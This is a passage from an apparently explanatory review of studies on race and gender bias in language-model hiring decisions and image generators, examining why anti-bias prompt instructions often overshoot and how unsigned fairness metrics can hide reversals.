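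Such a tiny p-value doesn't show how large the difference was, because it also depends on the number of requests. The study's main measure has the same weakness, since it defines bias as 1 minus the p-value. By that measure, GPT-3.5's bias rose from 0.74 to 1.00. But any statistically significant difference scores more than 0.95, so the measure can hardly distinguish a slight bias from an extreme one. The finding that neither addition was dependable is therefore more reliable than any ranking of the two.

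Asking for reasons also made the models stricter. It cut the likelihood of hiring by 15% or 26%, depending on whether names or pronouns signalled gender, and by 34% to 40% when the prompt also included the diversity sentence. Karvonen and Marks, however, found higher acceptance rates when the prompt asked for reasoning. So the same kind of request can have the side effect of making a model stricter or more lenient toward every applicant.

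Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, yet most models offered them lower salaries. An instruction that pushes every answer toward women would widen the hiring gap while narrowing the salary gap.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, also found that asking models for their reasons did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some of them.

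### When everyone gets the same answer

An instruction can also bring the gap to zero by making the model fail at the decision itself. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested instructions modelled on those of Tamkin and colleagues with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each profile gave only a name and a few facts, such as years of experience and number of referrals.

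The score measures how much the decision varied when the same qualifications appeared under Asian, Black, Latino and white names. It runs from 0, when all four groups always get the same answer, to 50, when two groups always get a yes and the other two always get a no.

| Gemma 2B, hiring | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 8.6 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | −20 points |
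| Do not discriminate, it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | −36 points |
| Disregard affirmative action | 0 | −64 points |
| Demographics must not influence the decision | 0 | −64 points |

Gemma got the two perfect scores by rejecting every candidate, though it had accepted about 64% before. On university admissions, several of the instructions made Llama accept everyone.

Small models follow instructions poorly, so these failures are weak evidence about GPT-4o or Claude. They do show that a fairness score should be reported with an acceptance rate. The profiles here were even shorter than those used by Tamkin and colleagues, so short profiles alone probably don't explain their success.

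### Fairer on average, further from a blind decision

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) is the most direct retest of the 2023 result. Christian and Mazor first checked the original questions and found several faults. In two of the 70 scenarios, a yes was bad for the person, for example when the question was whether to suspend their account. The descriptions also varied with race and gender in unintended ways. One version called a white military recruit a "young person" with great potential, while the matching Black recruit had great potential "while young".

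Christian and Mazor dropped five scenarios and rewrote the other 65 so that the versions of each differed only in race, gender and the related grammar. They also wrote a version of each that left out race and gender, so they could see how the model answers without that information. Tamkin and colleagues didn't have this comparison.

They tested GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three instructions. All three reduced the average differences between groups to some extent, and to that extent the retest supports the 2023 finding. Both models still favoured Black people, though, and Qwen still favoured women under two of the three. The answers also moved further from the blind ones, as this table of average distances in log-odds shows.

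| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Read a version without the details, then decide | 3.81 | 7.25 |

In the fourth method, shown in the last row, the researchers put a redacted version of the profile into the conversation, as though the model had written it, and asked the model to consider only that version. Race and gender then no longer predicted the answers, but the answers were still far from those the model gave to the same redacted text in a fresh conversation.

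Both results can be true because the instructions often moved all groups in the same direction. For example, asking the models to ignore race and gender made both of them more likely to say yes. If everyone's chances rise by the same amount, there is no gap between groups, and the instruction has achieved equal treatment for matched candidates, but it has still changed the decision. Someone who asks a model to ignore race presumably wants the answer it would have given without that information, and none of these instructions produced that answer.

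A large distance does not always mean a different decision, because a model that is almost certain of its answer can move several units of log-odds without changing a yes to a no. Some of the movement may come from the mere addition of a sentence rather than from what it says, as it can with image prompts.

Averages also hid reversals in individual scenarios. For a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's race or gender. On the same decision, Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. Both are overcorrections in the strict sense, and both left the model further from equal treatment than before. The shifts went in opposite directions, so the instructions don't push every model toward the same group.

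### What could reconcile the results

The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. Percentage gaps can hide bias in a model that approves most candidates, which may be why the simple résumé tests showed so little of it. But Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds and still found a large improvement.

A more likely explanation is how the prompt describes the person. The best scores in the 2023 study came from profiles that stated race and gender outright, as in "a 30-year-old white female accountant", so an instruction to ignore race referred to words a few lines above it. In the résumé studies, the signal was usually a name or a college, so the model had to connect the instruction with a cue not labelled as demographic. That can't be the only difficulty, though, because the Japanese instruction explicitly mentioned the cue and still had little effect.

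The position of the instruction may also matter. Tamkin and colleagues put it at the end, just before the answer, while Karvonen and Marks put it before the company description and the résumé, so pages of other material followed it. Neither study tested the same instruction in both places.

The 2023 result comes from Claude 2.0 alone, and the later studies found that the same sentence can help one model and do nothing for another. *DeFrame* (2026), which mainly tested small and medium-sized models, found that anti-bias prompts reduced bias but did not make the models' answers consistent when the question was framed differently.

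One fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. It would give the same résumés to the same models, with and without company details, and add an anti-bias instruction, an unrelated sentence of the same length, or nothing to each version. It would need to record log-odds and acceptance rates as well as gaps. Each of these studies makes some of those comparisons, but none makes them all.

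## Do recent language models already lean the other way?

When researchers added anti-bias instructions to hiring prompts, most of the gaps they measured still favoured women or Black candidates. The instructions may have caused this lean, or the models may already have had it. The audit by Gao and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations because its hiring prompt contains nothing about fairness. GPT-3.5-turbo was the exception among the 14 models in the study, with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names.

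### Fourteen models, one prompt

Each model judged the same 24,024 pairs for race, and all but one also judged 48,048 pairs for gender. The table shows eight of the models. A plus sign means the model favoured White or male candidates, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female ones. The third and fourth columns count the pairs in which only one candidate got a yes.

| Model and release year | Said yes to | Only the White candidate | Only the Black candidate | Race gap | Gender gap |
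|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
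| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

All 13 models released after 2023 had a race gap below zero. Seven of those gaps were clear, two were borderline, and four were small enough to be due to chance. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women, and the other two had no measurable gap. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment in which large American employers favoured White-coded names by 1.6 points.

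Within OpenAI's line, the race gap went from +2.12 in GPT-3.5-turbo to −0.61 in GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 in GPT-5.4-mini, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### What the split pairs show

The result depends entirely on the pairs that split. If race made no difference, the White candidate would win about half of them. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which split 1,396 pairs, that would be about 698 wins, and chance would rarely shift the count by more than 40. The White candidate won 953. GPT-5.4-mini's split pairs divided 871 to 904, a difference well within what chance would produce.

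The size of the gap depends on how many pairs split as well as on how lopsided the splits are:

gap = share of pairs that split × (share of splits won by White candidates − share won by Black candidates)

Gemma 4 split only 2.3% of its pairs, but 65% of those splits went to the Black candidate. For Llama 3.1 8B the share was 60%, but it split 15% of its pairs, so its overall gap was more than four times as large.

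Names can affect decisions even when the gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions within 7.4% of its pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%. Only the name differed within a pair, so unless the model's answers vary from run to run, the name changed those decisions, though without consistently helping one race.

The models' overall acceptance rates also differed a lot, so log-odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points. The published rates imply that GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names by about 0.26 in log-odds, while Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by about 0.12. So the later models lean the other way on race, but by this measure none leans as strongly as GPT-3.5-turbo did.

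### Choosing between a man and a woman

The evidence of a lean toward women is broader. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each model then saw the same two CVs with the names swapped, so a model that ignored the names would pick women half the time.

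The 22 models picked the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and the preference for women was statistically significant in every model. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, the difference disappeared.

The preference for women also nearly disappeared when the models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored very slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't significant for any single model. Having to choose between two similar CVs seems to turn a tiny preference into a decision. This also happens with other irrelevant details, such as order, since the models picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. Language models wrote all the CVs, so the candidates may have been more alike than real applicants.

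JobFair, an earlier benchmark from 2024, had ten models score real résumés. Seven of the models showed significant bias against men in at least one industry.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, extended the forced choice to other decisions. Across 20 models, women won 56.4% of the choices when the outcome was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage. When the outcome was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models picked men only 51.3% of the time, whereas a general preference for women would have led them to pick men more often. For race, most of the models showed no significant preference over good outcomes, even when the prompt stated each candidate's ethnicity. This fits the small race gaps in the audit by Gao and colleagues better than a strong reversal.

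### Was there a lean toward men to reverse?

Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, so their results can't show that bias reversed between earlier and later models. Other studies of GPT-3.5 suggest a gender bias in the opposite direction.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with comparable records. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, found a similar result with a different task. They gave models little more than an applicant's first name and asked them to write an email announcing the hiring decision, without telling them what the decision was. GPT-3.5 accepted women more often than men in all three racial groups tested. It accepted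 white men 25.1% of the time, significantly below the average of 26.1%.

Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favoured women and every non-white group in the tests by Tamkin and colleagues. So the lean toward women is at least as old as the supposed lean toward men. These studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they set different tasks (a score, an email and a yes-or-no answer), so their results don't show that Gao and colleagues measured anything incorrectly. But they do make one audit of GPT-3.5-turbo weak evidence of how models behaved in 2023.

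Recent models don't all lean the same way. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six mid-sized open models more than 330,000 real job adverts from India and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to call back. Most of the models, all from 2024, favoured men. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 8B chose the woman 41% of the time, although it slightly favoured women in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

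The likely reason is that these models had no CVs to read. The candidates differed only in "Mr." or "Ms.", so a model could only choose based on which gender it associated with the job, which tended to be men for construction and women for personal care. The answers also depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B chose the woman 11% of the time when told to act as a disagreeable person, and more than 95% of the time when told to act as someone very open to experience.

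When the candidates in a test really differ, the results can be nearly balanced. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark that compares scores for the same résumé with and without demographic details, found small gender gaps in GPT-4o's scores, which favoured men in some professions and women in others.

### Black men and Hispanic applicants

A racial gap averaged across genders can also hide opposite results for men and women. In the study by An, Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave these average scores, relative to white men with similar records.

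| Group | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| White women | +0.22 |
| Black women | +0.38 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

Black men scored lower than white men, while Black women scored higher than white women. These gaps nearly cancel out, so averaged over both genders, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points lower than white ones. If an employer hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of all applicants, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than comparable white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

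This may not be limited to GPT-3.5. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the 2025 journal version of the study reports lower scores for Black men and higher ones for Black women in newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, but their tables give each race gap for men and women combined, so a model that slightly favours Black names overall could still penalise Black men.

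That audit used only distinctively Black and White names, so it has no results for Hispanic applicants. The Maryland study covers five models from 2023 and more than two million emails, and it found that White applicants often did better than Hispanic ones. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate of the six groups in three of the five models. GPT-3.5 accepted Hispanic women most often and Hispanic men least often, a difference that a single figure for Hispanic applicants would also have hidden. The gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates was small in every model, from 1.6 to 3.8 points.

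### A few words can change the direction

In the Maryland study, a small change to the prompt was also enough to shift the results. When the prompt didn't include the applicant's qualifications, Mistral 7B accepted 77.3% of white women and 76.5% of white men, a negligible difference. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 42.9% of white women and 52.8% of white men, a gap of about ten points in men's favor.

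Job adverts can have a similar effect. The linguistic-triggers study had six small open models act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's race and no other background. One version of each advert used inclusive language, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that can be code for excluding people.

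| Candidate | Inclusive advert | Coded advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average score with either advert, but the gap between Black and White candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points lower than White ones when the advert used coded language.

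The adverts partly explain the inclusive result, in which the model recommended the job more strongly to a Black candidate. Some of them said that candidates from underrepresented backgrounds were welcome, and the model had no information about the candidate except race.

For gender, the study compared adverts full of competitive language with adverts about cooperation. Women scored slightly below men with the competitive adverts (6.72 against 6.85) and above them with the cooperative ones (7.53 against 7.11). The competitive wording clearly lowered women's scores, but the study didn't test whether women's and men's scores differed significantly for either type of advert.

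Even the mention of gender can matter. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured which pronoun six open models used for a person with a given physical trait, such as long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an explicit instruction, as a typical bias test does. For two versions of a prompt, they defined the shift as

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

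where each change is the difference in that pronoun's share of the probability. If "he" falls from 60% to 30% and "they" rises from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.3. Across most of the models it averaged about 0.5, which is very large for a change of framing. The models moved away from "he" and mainly toward "they", with "she" somewhere in between.

Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias benchmarks. The measured bias changed significantly and sometimes reversed. Both benchmarks test pronouns, so this doesn't show that a hiring result would reverse in the same way. But it explains why one prompt, even one that Gao and colleagues ran on tens of thousands of pairs, can't establish how a model treats gender in general. A large sample reduces random error but not the effect of the prompt's wording.

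### Where the female animals went

A model that favours women as job applicants may still leave them out of its stories. For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) of the University of Washington asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. The prompt didn't indicate the animal's gender. They collected 23,800 stories about bears, birds, cats, dogs, mice, pigs and rabbits, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to the main animal. They compared the results with an earlier survey in which about 1,300 people completed almost the same story.

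| Author | Feminine | Masculine | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

Only 513 of the stories had a female main character, and more than half of those were about cats. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories.

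The people in the survey wrote only about a river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. The models used about a fifth fewer masculine pronouns than people did and about four-fifths fewer feminine ones. Avoiding gender made the stories look more neutral, but almost all the animals that did have a gender were male.

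In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suggests that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. Walsh calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how most of these models were trained.

The names models invent can also follow stereotypes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked models to invent names for people in various occupations. The models gave few female names to orthopaedic surgeons but mostly female names to obstetricians and gynaecologists. So the group a model favours in hiring is a poor guide to who appears when it invents a person.

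### Did post-training cause the change?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training moved models away from the pro-White patterns in their original training text and past neutral, then back toward neutral as the techniques improved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already raised a similar possibility in *Hire Me or Not?* (2024) after finding that GPT-4o-mini favoured women, contrary to traditional stereotypes.

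Several facts fit the idea that developers' training produced this lean. The later models come from eight companies, and their race gaps all point the same way. Human employers in field experiments favoured White names, so a model that merely imitated them should do the same. The move from "he" to "they" when a prompt mentions gender is also what one would expect if developers rewarded careful answers about gender.

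The published data give little support to another of the arguments. Gao and colleagues note that models with a larger lean on race tend to have a larger lean on gender, as they would if one mechanism produced both. Their published gaps give a correlation of about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so there is no sign that the two leans go together among the later models. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gender gap and no clear race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap and a modest gender gap.

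The original training data could also have changed. Newer collections of text probably contain more discussion of discrimination in hiring, including the famous experiments on it. Gao and colleagues took the names they used from the lists in those experiments, so a newer model may have been trained on text saying that employers wrongly rejected applicants with exactly these names. It could have picked up a lean from such text before any post-training.

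Model size is another possibility. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B, released a few months later, had no measurable race gap. Those two models also differ in other ways.

The animal stories count against the claim that post-training pushes models toward women in general. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals masculine, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4o. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably contributed to differences between the models, but they expected developers to have paid far more attention to doctors and flight attendants than to talking animals. Post-training may well have changed familiar cases such as hiring but not others. But this version of the hypothesis fits almost any pattern of results unless someone specifies in advance which cases the training covered.

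The most useful test would give the same profiles to one model before and after post-training. Many open-weight models are available in both forms. The earlier version may not reliably answer yes or no, but researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words. If it leans toward White names and the finished model leans toward Black ones, post-training is responsible. If both lean toward Black names, the cause came before post-training. Versions saved partway through post-training could show which step caused the change. Gao and Kreiss consider both training on example instructions and training on human feedback likely causes of the shifts they saw, but their study couldn't separate the two.

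Running the audit on more models from 2023 would also help, because it would show whether GPT-3.5-turbo was typical. Using names that don't come from well-known experiments would help too.

### Adding an instruction to a model that already favours women

Whatever the cause, whether an instruction helps depends on which way the model already leans. Suppose an employer adds a sentence meant to help women, and it moves the gender gap by 2 points in their favour. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap would shrink from +1.92 to −0.08, almost zero. Claude 3 Haiku's gap, which already favours women, would widen from −5.80 to −7.80.

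Real instructions don't have such a predictable effect, but the linguistic-triggers study is a related example. White candidates scored slightly lower than Black candidates with the coded adverts, and the inclusive adverts widened that gap. The study didn't give its recruiters a neutral advert, so it can't show how much of the change came from the inclusive wording and how much from the coded wording. Gerszberg and colleagues report that an older model, LLaMA 13B, was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of their bias-mitigation prompts. The model may have favoured women without the prompt, so that ratio alone doesn't show how much the prompt added.

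An employer therefore needs to measure the gap under its own baseline prompt before writing a correction, and a few dozen test applications won't be enough. If about 6% of pairs split, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundred pairs would yield only about six that help measure the gap. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap would require roughly 1,200 pairs.

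## Why do corrections overshoot?

Adding the same sentence about diversity to a prompt left some image models short of an even gender split, while others went from showing no women to showing no men. Several mechanisms could produce this, and more than one can affect the same image. Researchers have tested some of them directly, while others are inferred from how the models work or from experiments on simpler tasks.

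### The same push from different starting points

An instruction has the same wording whether the model draws women 10% of the time or 70% of the time. Suppose that it multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by a fixed number, k. The odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so a share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the baseline share is p, the new share is

(k × p) ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

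The table uses k = 9. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| Women at baseline | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 70% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The same push brings the model that starts at 10% women to an even split, but it is wrong for the rest. The model that starts at 30% goes from 20 points below an even split to 29 points above it. A model that starts at 25% would end at 75%, which is equally far from balance, so any model that starts above 25% ends up further from balance than it began. The models at 70% and 90% already produced more women than men, and the push increases that skew.

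We work in odds because when a language model converts its internal scores into probabilities, raising one option's score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives an effect of this kind for activation editing, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that the effects of prompt examples and activation edits add up on the log-odds scale, which means they multiply the odds. But they mainly used yes-or-no questions about personality, so applying this odds model to pictures of people is an inference.

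A fixed push can't fully explain the image results either. When Raza and colleagues asked for diversity, the share of women among Imagen 4's nurses fell from 100% to 40%. A fixed push toward women could not have lowered that share, so the instruction seems to have worked as a request for variety in that case. Ten images per condition are also far too few to estimate k.

### Two corrections at once

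The last column of the table shows the result when a hidden system prompt applies the push and the user, unaware of it, applies it again. A model that starts at 10% women goes to 50% and then to 90%. In log-odds, the sum is −2.2 + 2.2 + 2.2 = +2.2, so the two instructions together completely reverse the original skew, although either one alone would have produced an even split. If post-training has already made the model lean in the same direction, that adds another push.

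Nobody seems to have tested this directly on an image product. If a developer can switch off prompt rewriting, a simple experiment would be to run the same request with and without the rewriter, and with and without the user's instruction. The results would be informative only if the rewriter adds demographic wording.

There is some evidence that instructions about different attributes can shift the same attribute. In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about career success, such as a janitor who became a school superintendent. With no instruction about demographics, 98.5% of the people shown were men. When the prompt offered a choice of "male" or "female", 71% were men. When it offered a choice of nine races and didn't mention gender, 54% were men.

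So the list of races did more to balance gender than the list of genders. The later prompts also specified a single person facing forward, which may explain part of the drop from 98.5% but not the difference between the two lists. A developer who adds an instruction about race may therefore also change the gender balance.

### Each picture is made without the others

"Diverse" describes a set, so a single portrait can't be diverse. If a product sends ten separate requests for a diverse portrait, the model should choose the gender at random each time, showing a woman about half the time. If it instead treats "diverse" as "not the usual person", and the usual person is a man, all ten pictures will show women. This explanation is an inference for image models, but language models fail in a very similar way on simpler tasks.

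In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Across 200 separate requests, the model answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The instruction clearly affected the model's answers, but the model treated the distribution as if it specified one correct answer.

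They also asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the answers were 42. After they added "Do not pick 42", the model never picked it, but its answers were still lopsided, with 37 making up 52% of them. This is probably the closest parallel to an instruction to avoid a stereotype.

Turning up the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, can't fix this. The model favoured A so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

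Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. In OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the average error rose from 0.24 before post-training to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages. One likely reason is that rewarding a model for the single best answer makes repeating that answer the best strategy.

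More capable models still repeat themselves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, which can have many correct solutions. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the model's eight answers to each problem included an average of only 1.16 different solutions.

### Stating the exact percentages

A vague word like "diverse" might be the problem, in which case exact numbers should help. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested this by giving six language models target percentages for gender and race from the US Census Bureau. Each model wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat, one per request. The table shows the genders and races in their prompts, leaving out a small "other" category.

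| | Women | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50.5% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 41.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.7% | 57.2% | 27.1% | 10.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 70.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.2% | 51.3% | 42.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.7% | 45.0% | 10.3% | 15.6% | 29.1% |

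Four of the six models wrote too many women, and GPT-4o wrote no Hispanic people at all. Coat colours were supposed to be spread evenly over seven options but were skewed just as badly, with green making up 96% of Llama 3.3's coats. This suggests that the models generally fail to draw at random, and that demographic skew is one symptom. The experiment had no condition without the percentages, so the results don't show which of these skews are overcorrections and which are the models' defaults.

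Bonna and colleagues got better results. When they asked DALL·E 3 for 50% men and 50% women, 56% of the 200 people were men, a difference that chance could explain. Requesting five images at a time, each for a different headline, may have helped by giving the model at least a small set to balance.

All of this applies most directly to systems in which a language model chooses or describes the person. A diffusion model starts each picture from fresh random noise, so it makes something like a random draw. Raza and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion XL Turbo on their own computer, where no commercial software could rewrite their prompts, and the nurses it generated still went from all white to all Black. A large shift in the odds explains this better than a language model's inability to choose at random.

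### Asking for the whole set in one go

Asking for the whole set in a single request reduces the error, as we would expect if the trouble is that each request is separate. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 answers in one response, the average error over five targets fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Zhao and colleagues saw a smaller improvement with lists of 1,000. On a 70/30 split, eight of their 11 models missed the target by about 30 percentage points in separate requests, while the worst miss in a single response was 16 points. On harder distributions, most models failed with both methods.

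A list can have the right totals without being random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found lists that repeated the same values every ten items. It also found that, across lists, the values in the first one or two positions didn't match the target distribution. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) also found that items in a list depended heavily on one another.

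This is harmless for a teacher who wants ten engineers and uses all ten, but it matters for a product that shows one picture per request, because each user gets the equivalent of the first item on the list. If ten thousand people each ask for one engineer, they could still all get versions of the same choice.

Small models may fail even to list possible outcomes with usable probabilities. *Sample What You Say* (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters for such a list, and for 46 of 100 targets every probability it wrote was zero. GPT-4o's result therefore may not carry over to a small, cheap model used as a rewriter.

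### When the answer is already fixed

Corrections overshoot when the same instruction applies to every prompt. An even demographic split is a sensible target for "a farmer" but not for "a pope", and the instruction will introduce errors wherever history, the meaning of a word or the user's request already determines who should appear. Google's Gemini is the best-known case, and Wan and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for historical groups.

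Strictly speaking, this often isn't overcorrection, because a correction can't pass a target of 0% women.

This mechanism has the most direct test. In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of correcting Stable Diffusion 3.5 on 60 subjects: 20 open ones such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender such as "actress", and 20 with a fixed race such as "Maasai person". One method pushed each image toward a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. The other first used a language model to identify which attributes the prompt left open.

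Two scores separate the two kinds of error:

precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that belong

If every generated CEO is a man, precision is 1 but recall is ½, because women are missing. If the generated popes include men and women, recall is 1 but precision is ½. The random push raised recall and lowered precision, and checking the context first avoided most of the loss in precision. The pushing technique was otherwise the same, so it is fair to blame that loss on the missing context check. Adobe's Firefly, a commercial generator, also had high recall and lower precision.

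The measured harm depends on which roles evaluators treat as having fixed demographics. *FairImagen* (2025) counts female blacksmiths as a fairness prompt's error, on the grounds that the word implies a man, but Friedrich and colleagues list "craftsman" as open to everyone. A female blacksmith is unusual, while a female pope contradicts the historical record, so a test that treats them alike will exaggerate how often diversity instructions go wrong.

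Language models can make the same mistake in text. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions for which treating groups differently may be correct. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men and not to women. Across ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias could backfire on such questions.

### Scores that miss a reversal

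A weak evaluation lets a developer release a model that has overshot its target, though it doesn't cause the overshoot. In the table above, one push raises the share of women from all four baselines, so a test that checks only for an increase would count all four as successes, including any that overshot. OpenAI's one published result for DALL·E 2's correction came from a test of this kind.

The correction fixed one model, overshot in another and made two existing skews worse, but only the four separate results, with the direction of each skew, show this. The average distance from an even split barely changes, from 30 points to 31. The average share of women rises from 50%, which looks balanced, to 81%.

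Unsigned scores are common. *DebFilter* (2026), which corrects gender in image models, uses

Δ = |F − 50| ÷ 50

where F is the percentage of women. Both 10% and 90% give 0.8. *EquiSteer* (2026) also reports distance from the target without a sign. In its tests the scores fell nearly to zero, and near zero the direction hardly matters. The blind spot is serious for partial corrections, where a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 could mean 20% women or 80%.

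*Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) reports both a signed and an absolute score. Tests of decisions need the same care. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the gender in professional biographies and found an effect in the model's internal scores that almost never changed its final answer. Some measures detected the effect but not its direction, and averages over the whole test could miss it.

We can only infer how much these scores contribute to overshooting. A developer who tries ten wordings and keeps the one that most raises the share of women will tend to pick the strongest correction, even if a weaker one would have been enough. None of the companies has published enough about how it chose its wording to show whether this happened.

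### A target, a baseline and a running count

If the odds model is roughly right, it also gives the size of the push that a correction needs. For a target share t and a baseline p, the right multiplier is

k = [t ÷ (1 − t)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

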